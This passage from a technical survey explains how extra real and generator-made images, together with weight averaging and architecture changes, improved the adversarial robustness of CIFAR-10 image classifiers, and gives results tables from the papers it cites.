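None of the penalties or augmentations beat early stopping by the end of training. They also left peak robust accuracy about the same or lowered it, while the extra images raised it by 6.5 points. With the extra images, robust accuracy fluctuated widely late in training instead of declining steadily, so early stopping was still useful for picking a good version of the network.

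### How much early stopping explains

Robust overfitting makes it hard to compare training methods, because one can look better only because its developers stopped training at a better time. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% under the attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the published 56.6% for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements to the 2018 PGD method.

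They had picked the best checkpoint by test accuracy, which favours their result. The effect is probably small, because choosing by 1,000 held-out training images instead made the result only 0.2 points worse on the smaller network. The choice of attack matters more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two losses on WideResNet-28-10, with early stopping for both and a stronger set of attacks. TRADES reached 51.91% and PGD training 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten runs of PGD training. The 9.6-point lead in the TRADES paper therefore came mostly from when training stopped and similar details, but a lead of about one point seems real.

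### Half a million images from Tiny Images

Rice and colleagues took their extra images from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019), who wanted more training data without the expense of labelling it by hand. Carmon and colleagues drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures don't show any of its ten classes. Their method had four steps.

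1. They trained an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to distinguish eleven categories, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these".
2. They used its scores to select 50,000 further images for each class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image.
3. They trained another ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, which reached 96.0% clean accuracy, and used its predictions as labels for the 500,000 selected images. Labels of this kind are known as pseudo-labels.
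4. They trained a new WideResNet-28-10 on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss, β = 6 and ten attack steps. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10, so each original image appeared about ten times as often as each extra one.

The final network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest attack that Carmon and colleagues tried. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 59.53%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which was deeper and had the same width factor. Without the extra images, the same training settings failed because the network overfitted.

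Extra images don't make a network robust without adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same 550,000 images in the ordinary way, it had 96.4% clean accuracy, only 0.4 points more than with CIFAR-10 alone, and zero robust accuracy. Stronger data augmentation, which produces more variations of the original images instead of adding new ones, improved clean accuracy but gave essentially no gain in robustness.

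### Why imperfect labels are enough

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, but most will be right because an ordinary classifier is already accurate on unaltered images. Robustness mainly requires the prediction to stay the same under attack, and the TRADES penalty for changed predictions doesn't use labels.

In the Gaussian model, a learner can still learn the right direction when many labels are wrong. Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong. Each wrong label turns a contribution of +θ* into −θ*, so the signal in the average of y · x shrinks to (1 − 2p) θ*. If a third of the labels are wrong, a third of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. The learner can make up for the weaker signal with about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples, which is nine times as many for p = 1/3 and 1.2 times for p = 0.04.

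Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, the extra data that robustness requires can be entirely unlabelled. A learner with just enough labelled examples for modest ordinary accuracy can reach high robust accuracy by labelling further examples itself. It needs only a constant factor more examples than it would if all the labels were supplied.

They tested the idea on SVHN, which has a core training set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000. With a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy against PGD. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, they used extra images and kept the labels of only 8,000 original images, and still got higher robust accuracy than from adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled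 images alone.

### Separating data from network size

The 2019 result compared networks that different groups had trained. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks under controlled conditions and combined the choices that had worked best. Their 2020 recipe uses TRADES, a smooth activation function called Swish in place of ReLU, and weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights from many training steps. Averaging keeps robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 passes, so the exact stopping point matters less.

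The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results, with the network of Carmon and colleagues in the first row. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Recipe | Network | Extra real images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.80% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.88% |
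| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.86% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.20% |

For WideResNet-70-16, the extra images added 8.7 points of robust accuracy and 5.8 points of clean accuracy. With the extra images, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, added only 3.1 points of robust accuracy. The better recipe added another 3.3 points for the smaller network. The smaller network with extra images beat the larger one without them by 5.6 points of robust accuracy.

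The two WideResNet-70-16 runs also differed in batch size and learning-rate schedule, so the 8.7 points may not come from the images alone. The schedule probably mattered little, since Gowal and colleagues found that the two schedules differed by only 0.24 points on this network with extra images. In their separate comparison on WideResNet-28-10 with the plain 2018 loss, the extra images added between 5.9 and 7.8 points at equal batch sizes from 128 to 1,024. Without extra images, doubling the number of passes from 200 to 400 lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%, so longer training was not a substitute for them.

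They also trained networks of twelve sizes with and without the extra images, again with the 2018 loss. The table shows robust accuracy for the smallest and largest networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% | 7.9 |
| Gain from size | 2.4 | 2.7 | |

The extra images helped the larger network only slightly more than the smaller one, so the gains from data and network size were almost independent. Over this range, the gain from extra data was about three times the gain from a larger network.

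### Quantity, relevance and the missing pool

More images don't always help. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection from 80 Million Tiny Images with a different classifier and took the 200,000, 500,000 or one million highest-scoring pictures. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89%, respectively. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs, so the second half-million images brought no measurable benefit in this test. Gowal and colleagues think this is because lower-ranked images are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy rose by 1.32 points when 70% of each batch, instead of 50%, came from the larger pool.

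Carmon and colleagues found that extra images still helped when half of them were random pictures from the collection. But in their version of the Gaussian model, if only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the learner needs 1/α² times as many in total, or a hundred times as many when one in ten is relevant.

Finding suitable extra images is a serious obstacle for most datasets other than CIFAR-10. The designers of CIFAR-10 drew it from a collection more than a thousand times its size, so half a million similar pictures were available in the same format. SVHN also came with its own extra set. Most datasets have no such pool, and images from another source can differ in subject, style or quality. Where new images are rare or expensive to collect, as with many medical scans, being able to use them without labels helps little. Researchers therefore trained generative models on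 the original dataset to produce synthetic images.

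## The first gains from synthetic images

In 2021, three papers replaced the extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images with samples from generative models trained only on the original training set. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used one million synthetic images. The same DeepMind group expanded part of that work into *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which used up to 100 million. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), developed independently, added a theory of when robustness learned on synthetic images carries over to real ones. Researchers also needed a substitute for Tiny Images because its creators had withdrawn the collection over offensive pictures and derogatory category names.

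### From 50,000 images to a million

The DeepMind papers keep the method of Carmon and colleagues but replace Tiny Images with a generator. Rebuffi and colleagues used the following procedure for CIFAR-10.

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images. The classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, has 95.68% clean accuracy on the test set.
2. Draw five million images from the generator.
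3. Give each image a pseudo-label from the ordinary classifier.
4. Keep the 100,000 images in each class that get the highest scores from the classifier, one million in total.
5. Fill every training batch with a fixed mixture of real and synthetic images.
6. Attack all the images in the batch, real and synthetic, with ten steps of PGD against the current weights, and update the weights to lower the TRADES loss.

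The synthetic images stay the same throughout training, and only their perturbations change. Developers can therefore generate the images once and reuse them for many classifiers. But generating them takes a lot of computation. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards to generate one million CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model that took 250 steps per image.

It is unclear whether the filtering in the fourth step helps. The highest-scoring images are not a representative sample. Filtering worsened the FID of the diffusion model's images from 3.28 to 6.84, but improved the FID of a much weaker generator's images from 36.88 to 26.44. Gowal and colleagues later described using unfiltered images from the diffusion model, yet both papers list the same accuracies for networks trained on its images, so these results can't show whether filtering helps.

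### The mixing ratio

The training loss is a weighted average of the losses on the two kinds of image:

loss = α · (average loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (average loss on synthetic images)

The method is ordinary adversarial training when α = 1 and uses only synthetic images when α = 0. Rebuffi and colleagues mostly used α = 0.3, so a batch of 1,024 contains about 307 real and 717 synthetic images. They trained for the equivalent of 800 passes through CIFAR-10, or 40 million images. Each real image therefore appeared about 240 times and each of the million synthetic images about 28 times.

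A higher α makes the training images more realistic on average but less varied, so the best value depends on the generator. For the crudest generator in these papers, the best share of real images was 80%. Sehwag and colleagues used equal numbers of real and synthetic images in each batch and gave the real ones a weight of 0.4 in the loss. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which used images from a later diffusion model to train classifiers with provable robustness, 30% real images worked best.

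### Weight averaging and CutMix

Rice and colleagues had found that data augmentation methods such as cutout and mixup did no better than early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues got a different result when they combined augmentation with weight averaging, which was already part of the 2020 recipe. After every update of the trained weights θ, they moved the averaged weights θ′ slightly towards them:

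θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With decay rate τ, the average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − τ) updates, which is 200 for τ = 0.995 and 1,000 for τ = 0.999. With batches of 512 images, 1,000 updates are about ten passes through CIFAR-10.

Averaging weights works somewhat like an ensemble of the networks from different moments in training, and an ensemble works best when its members are different but equally good. Robust overfitting reduces this benefit because the later networks are worse than the earlier ones, which count for less and less in the average. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most when another method keeps robust accuracy from falling.

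Their experiments with mixup supported this. Without averaging, mixup prevented the decline in robust accuracy but reached a lower peak than the usual random cropping. With averaging, it did better than cropping. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, worked better still. It also prevented the decline, and its peak was about as high as that of cropping even without averaging. The best decay rates also fit the explanation, since CutMix did best with a long average (τ = 0.999) and cropping with a much shorter one (τ = 0.9925).

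The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All results use weight averaging. The two DeepMind papers used their own set of attacks, which gives results within 0.13 points of AutoAttack's for their main CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Extra images | Cropping | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | None | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.17% | 60.07% |
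| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 real | 65.88% | 66.56% |

Without extra images, CutMix added about three points for both networks. Across ten training runs of the smaller network, the standard deviation was 0.39 points with cropping and 0.24 with CutMix, so this gain is well beyond chance. One million synthetic images added about twice as much as CutMix. With extra images, real or synthetic, CutMix helped only the larger network, and it made the smaller one slightly worse when the extra images were real. Rebuffi and colleagues think the smaller network lacks the capacity to benefit from both CutMix and extra images.

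### Four generators compared

The synthetic images in the table come from an early diffusion model, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Gowal and colleagues compared it with BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and VDVAE. The first two are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and rebuild the images from those codes, and can then turn random codes into new images.

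They also built a deliberately poor generator. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which the images vary most) and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the results. They then produced Gaussian samples, which are extremely blurry, by drawing random points from this distribution and converting them back into images.

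FID alone can't show whether a generator will be useful. A generator that only reproduced its training images would have an almost perfect FID but add nothing new to the training data. Gowal and colleagues therefore also measured how well each generator's images cover the test set.

1. Take 10,000 synthetic images and the 10,000 test images, and convert each into a list of features with the network used for FID.
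2. For each synthetic image, find the test image with the most similar features.
3. Count how many different test images come up as a closest match, and divide by 10,000.

If the synthetic images are all alike, many share the same closest match, so coverage is low. Even 10,000 real images from the CIFAR-10 training set cover only 52.27% of the test set.

The table gives the results with one million images from each generator. The robust accuracies are for WideResNet-28-10, which had 54.44% without synthetic images.

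| Generator | FID | Coverage of the test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The five generators rank in the same order by coverage as by robust accuracy, while FID wrongly places StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. But coverage doesn't predict the size of the gains. VDVAE covers almost three times as much of the test set as the Gaussian samples, yet its robust accuracy is only 0.14 points higher. DDPM covers only 0.8 points more than StyleGAN2, but its gain is 2.6 points larger. Gowal and colleagues advise treating the measure with caution because it relies on an inaccurate notion of distance between images.

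The gain from the Gaussian samples is 0.93 points, a little over twice the standard deviation between training runs. That is weak evidence by itself, but every share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some improvement. With less than 50% real images, robust accuracy was lower than with real images alone.

DDPM images could even replace the real ones. A WideResNet-28-10 trained only on DDPM images had 58.43% robust accuracy on the real test set, four points more than one trained only on the 50,000 real images. One trained only on BigGAN images had 43.34%. The network trained on one million BigGAN images was 51.61 points more accurate on new BigGAN images than on real ones, while the gap for DDPM was 5.74 points. BigGAN's images were easy to classify robustly, possibly because they were so similar to each other, but what the network learned from them transferred poorly to real images.

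### Results with 100 million images

Gowal and colleagues then increased the number of DDPM images to 100 million. The first row of the table gives results for the best earlier network trained without extra data, and the last row for the 2020 network trained with half a million real images.

| Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
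| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 real | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 2.5 points for both WideResNets when the number of synthetic images increased from one million to 100 million and training increased from the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10 to 2,000. The larger set required longer training because 2,000 passes amount to 100 million images, and after only 400 the network would not have seen most of the synthetic ones. The results don't show how much accuracy would have improved with longer training on the original million.

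A ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained with 100 million synthetic images, was more robust than a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights trained without synthetic images. The best network trained with synthetic images also had slightly higher robust accuracy than the one trained with real images from Tiny Images, but it needed 200 times as many extra images and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. An image from DDPM therefore helped much less than a suitable real one.

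Other datasets of small images showed gains too. Robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255 rose from 30.03% to 33.49% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN. It also rose from 21.56% to 26.66% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but the generator for that dataset had trained on the full ImageNet, so the gain relied partly on data outside the classifier's own training set.

Sehwag and colleagues got similar results with ten million DDPM images. Their WideResNet-34-10 had 87.0% clean and 60.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. Some of the 7.5-point gain in robust accuracy may come from differences in training, but the choice of generator clearly mattered, because images from StyleGAN gave only 52.5% in the same setup.

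### A bound on how robustness transfers

Sehwag and colleagues asked how robust a classifier trained on synthetic images will be on real ones. They defined the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an example to the nearest point that h misclassifies:

Rob(h, D) = average over (x, y) from D of [ smallest distance from x to any x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

They measured how far the synthetic distribution D̃ is from D with the conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd. Imagine pairing every real image of a class with a synthetic image of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The cwd is this smallest average distance, averaged over the classes. If both distributions contain each class equally often, then for every classifier:

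| Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D) | ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a synthetic cat is 0.5 from the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong and 0.2 from the real cat paired with it. That misclassified point is then at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 from the real cat. No misclassified point can be closer than 0.3 to the real cat, because it would then be closer than 0.5 to the synthetic one. The robustness of the two images therefore differs by at most 0.2, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

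The bound applies to the average distance from an image to the nearest error, whereas robust accuracy is the share of images for which that distance exceeds ε. Two classifiers can therefore have the same average and very different robust accuracies. If every image is 1.1ε from an error, robust accuracy is 100%, but if half are at 0.2ε and half at 2ε, the average is the same and robust accuracy is 50%.

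The cwd is also hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues introduced a substitute called ARC. It uses a discriminator, a classifier that tells real images from synthetic ones. An ordinary discriminator is no help in ranking generators. A ResNet-18 could identify DDPM images 98.3% of the time and those of six other generators at least 99.6% of the time. They therefore trained discriminators adversarially at a range of budgets. If the two distributions are close, a small perturbation is enough to make real and synthetic images indistinguishable, and accuracy falls quickly towards 50%. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

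ARC = ∫ (robust accuracy of the best discriminator at budget ε − ½) dε

If accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 50% as the budget rises from 0 to 2 units, ARC is ½ × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If it reaches 50% at 0.2 units instead, ARC is 0.05.

They tested the measure by adversarially training a ResNet-18 on one million images from each of seven generators, without any real images, and evaluating its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images.

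| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID is off by 1.7 places on average. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID, yet its images gave 11 points more robust accuracy than DiffBigGAN's. Seven generators are a small sample, but a random ordering would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching perfectly.

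The theory supports ARC less well than the experiment does. Sehwag and colleagues proved that cwd is at least 4 × ARC, with equality in a special case. A high ARC therefore means that two distributions are far apart, but a low ARC doesn't guarantee that they are close.

A related score, which used a robust discriminator to rate how realistic each image was, was less useful. When six million DDPM images were split into ten groups by this score, the best group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than the worst. But choosing the best ten million of 15 million images improved the WideResNet-34-10 only from 60.3% to 60.6%.

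### How samples from the same data can help

The generator trains on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so its samples contain no new observations of cats or ships. It isn't obvious how these samples can make the classifier more robust.

Sehwag and colleagues' analysis gives part of the answer. A classifier can lose robustness on new real images because it overfits its training images or because those images come from a different distribution. Training on 50,000 real images causes no distribution mismatch, but the loss from overfitting is large, as robust overfitting shows. Training on millions of synthetic images reduces overfitting but introduces a mismatch. Synthetic images help if the reduction in overfitting outweighs the mismatch. In the table above, it did so only for DDPM.

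Gowal and colleagues went further and listed conditions under which training on synthetic images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited capacity, the ordinary classifier must label every realistic image correctly and the generator must reproduce the true distribution exactly. For a network of unlimited capacity, the labels must still be correct, but the generator can be much worse. It only has to satisfy two conditions:

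- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing among the samples.
- No sample lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic image that has a different label.

A network of unlimited capacity can fit all the samples robustly, including the realistic images, which have correct labels. Unrealistic samples only waste capacity, unless one is so close to a realistic image that their labels conflict. Random samples are unlikely to cause such conflicts, since even strong black-box attacks need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example.

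Gowal and colleagues tested how much it matters if these conditions are violated. When they labelled the DDPM images with an ordinary classifier of 74.47% accuracy, robust accuracy was 58.15% for WideResNet-28-10 and 59.83% for WideResNet-70-16. That is 2.6 and 3.8 points less than with the better labels but still above the previous record of 57.14%. In another test, they treated BigGAN's images as the real data and trained on a mixture of 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images. As they included more BigGAN classes in the 1%, the larger networks improved more. With all ten classes, WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18. This agrees with the prediction that a large network can make up for a poor generator if some of the samples are realistic.

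The conditions explain the Gaussian result less well than Gowal and colleagues suggest. Their Gaussian samples vary in only 200 directions per class, apart from the final clipping of colour values, so most realistic images cannot appear. Even a generator that could produce any image would be very unlikely to produce a realistic one in a million blurry samples. The conditions also do not explain how a generator trained on 50,000 images could cover realistic images it has never seen.

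The generator's built-in assumptions may explain why synthetic images help. Any generator has to fill in what lies between its training images, and how it does so depends on its architecture and training method. If these suit photographs, the samples combine the training images with good general assumptions about what pictures look like, which the classifier's own training may lack.

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues illustrates this. In the earlier example with 10,000 numbers per data point, a learner with a single example had noise of size 5 in each weight, and an attacker could lower a typical score of 10,000 by about 10,200. A generator with no assumptions about the pattern would centre its samples on that noisy example. Averaging millions of them would give back the same noisy weights, so the synthetic data would be useless. But the true pattern might consist of blocks of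 100 equal numbers, much as neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. A generator designed on that assumption can average the example over each block, which reduces the noise from 5 to 0.5. If a learner then averages this generator's samples, the attacker can lower its score by only about 2,500. Both learners started from the same single example, so the improvement comes entirely from the generator's correct assumption.

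The experiments fit this account. All the generators that Gowal and colleagues compared used the same 50,000 images, yet the gains ranged from 0.93 to 6.29 points, so the generator's design must matter a great deal. The smallest gain came from treating each class as a normal distribution, which is a crude assumption. Leaked data are an unlikely explanation, because Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed with the developers of DDPM and VDVAE that both models were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. But the generators differ in many ways, and none of the three papers varied one design choice at a time, so the results don't show which of DDPM's assumptions are responsible.

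### Smaller gains in ordinary classification

Synthetic images had done far less for ordinary classifiers. Rebuffi and colleagues cite earlier work in which BigGAN images raised top-5 accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five that the classifier scores highest. Many researchers had concluded that generated images were too uniform to train good classifiers. Sehwag and colleagues showed that DDPM images are good enough for ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 on one million of them, with no real images, and it reached 94.8% clean accuracy. But they didn't report the accuracy of the same network trained on real images, so this result doesn't show a gain.

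The generator's quality can't be the only reason for the difference, because the real images that Carmon and colleagues added had barely improved ordinary training either. Ordinary training leaves a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy for extra images to close.

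## Better diffusion models and fifty million synthetic images

Within two years of the first DDPM experiments, newer diffusion models could produce more realistic images in far fewer steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested whether these images were better training data. They kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced the DDPM images with images from a newer model. They also used more images and trained for longer. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra real images rose from 66.11% to 70.69%. Several later groups, including Bartoldson and colleagues, built on their method.

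### What changed from the 2021 recipe

The new images came from the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2022. Unconditional EDM has an FID of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, and needs only about 20 sampling steps per image. Generating five million CIFAR-10 images took 10.9 hours on four graphics cards. Sehwag and colleagues had needed about twice as long to generate one million images with DDPM, though their cards may have been slower.

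Wang and colleagues also used no pseudo-labels. They used a class-conditional version of EDM, which generates an image of a requested class, and took that class as the label. For the sets of one million images, they still used an ordinary classifier to score five million images and kept the highest-scoring fifth. They did not filter the larger CIFAR sets, which had up to 50 million images.

Training used TRADES with β = 5, ten attack steps and weight averaging. It also used label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. When there were more than a million synthetic images, they made up 80% of each batch. The best network trained for 2,000 passes, or 100 million real and synthetic images, counting repeats. Each real image was used about 400 times, and each of the 50 million synthetic images 1.6 times on average.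 At the reported speed, this run takes about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

### Results on four datasets

The table compares Wang and colleagues' best networks with the best earlier ones, all WideResNet-70-16. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Earlier, no extra real images | Earlier, with extra real images | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
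| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 88.74% / 66.11% | 92.23% / 66.58% | 93.25% / 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 92.41% / 80.42% | 95.74% / 82.32% | 95.54% / 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63.56% / 34.64% | 69.15% / 36.88% | 75.22% / 42.67% |

Robust accuracy was 4.6, 4.4 and 8.0 points higher than that of the previous best networks trained without extra real images. The new networks also outperformed those trained with extra real images, which the best DDPM network had only roughly matched. Other evaluations support the ℓ∞ scores. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the same AutoAttack figure, and a later attack lowered it by only 0.01 points. The network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard in April 2026.

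Better labels may partly explain why CIFAR-100 gained the most. The ordinary classifier that would otherwise have supplied pseudo-labels is 96.15% accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 80.47% on CIFAR-100, so class-conditional generation avoids many more wrong labels on CIFAR-100. Image quality also improved more on CIFAR-100, where the FID fell from 5.58 with DDPM to 2.09 with EDM.

With WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy on SVHN rose from 61.09% to 64.01%. On TinyImageNet, the gain depended heavily on the generator's training data. One million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

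### Image quality and labels

The headline comparison changes the generator, the number of images and the length of training together. A fairer test of the generator keeps the other main settings the same, with one million images, WideResNet-28-10, batches of 1,024 and 800 passes. Rebuffi and colleagues got 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy with DDPM images, while Wang and colleagues got 91.43% and 63.96% with EDM images. This change accounts for about half of the smaller network's total improvement in robust accuracy from 60.73% to 67.31%, although small differences in training settings may have contributed.

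With better images, training also needed much less computation. WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with one million EDM images and 400 passes, about the same as with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 passes.

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps. The table gives results for WideResNet-28-10 with one million images. "Unconditional" means that EDM generated images without being given a class, and a classifier supplied pseudo-labels.

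| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust, class-conditional | FID, unconditional | Robust, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, robust accuracy was higher when FID was lower, but most of the gain came between five and ten steps. The standard deviation over five training runs with 20 steps was 0.12 points, so the differences beyond ten steps are small but probably real.

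FID does not explain the advantage of class-conditional images. Class-conditional images generated in ten steps have a worse FID than unconditional images generated in 20, yet they gave slightly higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%) and 1.2 points more clean accuracy, probably because their labels are more accurate. As in 2021, FID is also a poor predictor of robust accuracy across different kinds of generator. Even the five-step images gave higher robust accuracy than BigGAN images had, although the BigGAN images have a much lower FID.

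### The number of images and the length of training

Robust overfitting disappeared with enough synthetic images. For the next table, Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 for 400 passes in batches of 512. "Best" is the robust accuracy of the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training.

| Synthetic images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy when training ends |
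|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without synthetic images, robust accuracy fell by nine points after its peak. With 200,000, it fell by less than one point, and with 500,000 it didn't fall at all, so early stopping made almost no difference.

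The table suggests that going from one million to 50 million images adds only about one point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Short training is another explanation, because 400 passes with 70% synthetic images include only 14 million of them, so training never used most of the largest set.

Their longer runs support the second explanation. After 1,600 passes in batches of 2,048, the same network reached 66.34% with five million images, 67.10% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. Going from five to 20 million images added about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 after 400 passes. Even then, 50 million images were hardly better than 20 million for a network of this size.

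Longer training helped more than a larger set did. With 20 million images, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.84% after 400 passes to 65.63% after 800, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without synthetic images, going from 400 to 800 passes lowered robust accuracy from 44.89% to 44.58%, so synthetic images help partly by making longer training worthwhile.

Larger batches also helped. With five million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.21% at 512 and 65.50% at 2,048. With one million EDM images, none of five other data augmentation methods beat ordinary cropping and flipping, and one of them, CutMix, lowered robust accuracy by half a point.

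The choice of β also mattered less than in the original TRADES experiments. Raising it from 2 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 90.25%, while robust accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.4% and peaked at β = 5.

### Changes to the architecture and the loss

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for convolutional networks that gain more from adversarial training than standard ones do. They tested most of their changes on ImageNet before applying them to CIFAR-10.

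One change concerns the balance of width and depth. A network processes an image in several stages, and Peng and colleagues divided each stage's width (its number of channels) by its depth (its number of blocks), then averaged the results over all stages but the last. The standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, while the most robust networks in their sample had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, which means they were deeper and narrower. The other changes were:

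- shrinking the image later and more gradually in the first layers, which loses less detail;
- adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which amplify or weaken each channel according to its average value over the image;
- replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function.

Their modified WideResNet-70-16 scored 71.07% on RobustBench with 50 million synthetic images, only 0.38 points more than Wang and colleagues' standard network. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, the changes raised robust accuracy from 65.02% to 66.33%. The gains on ImageNet were much larger, at four to nine points.

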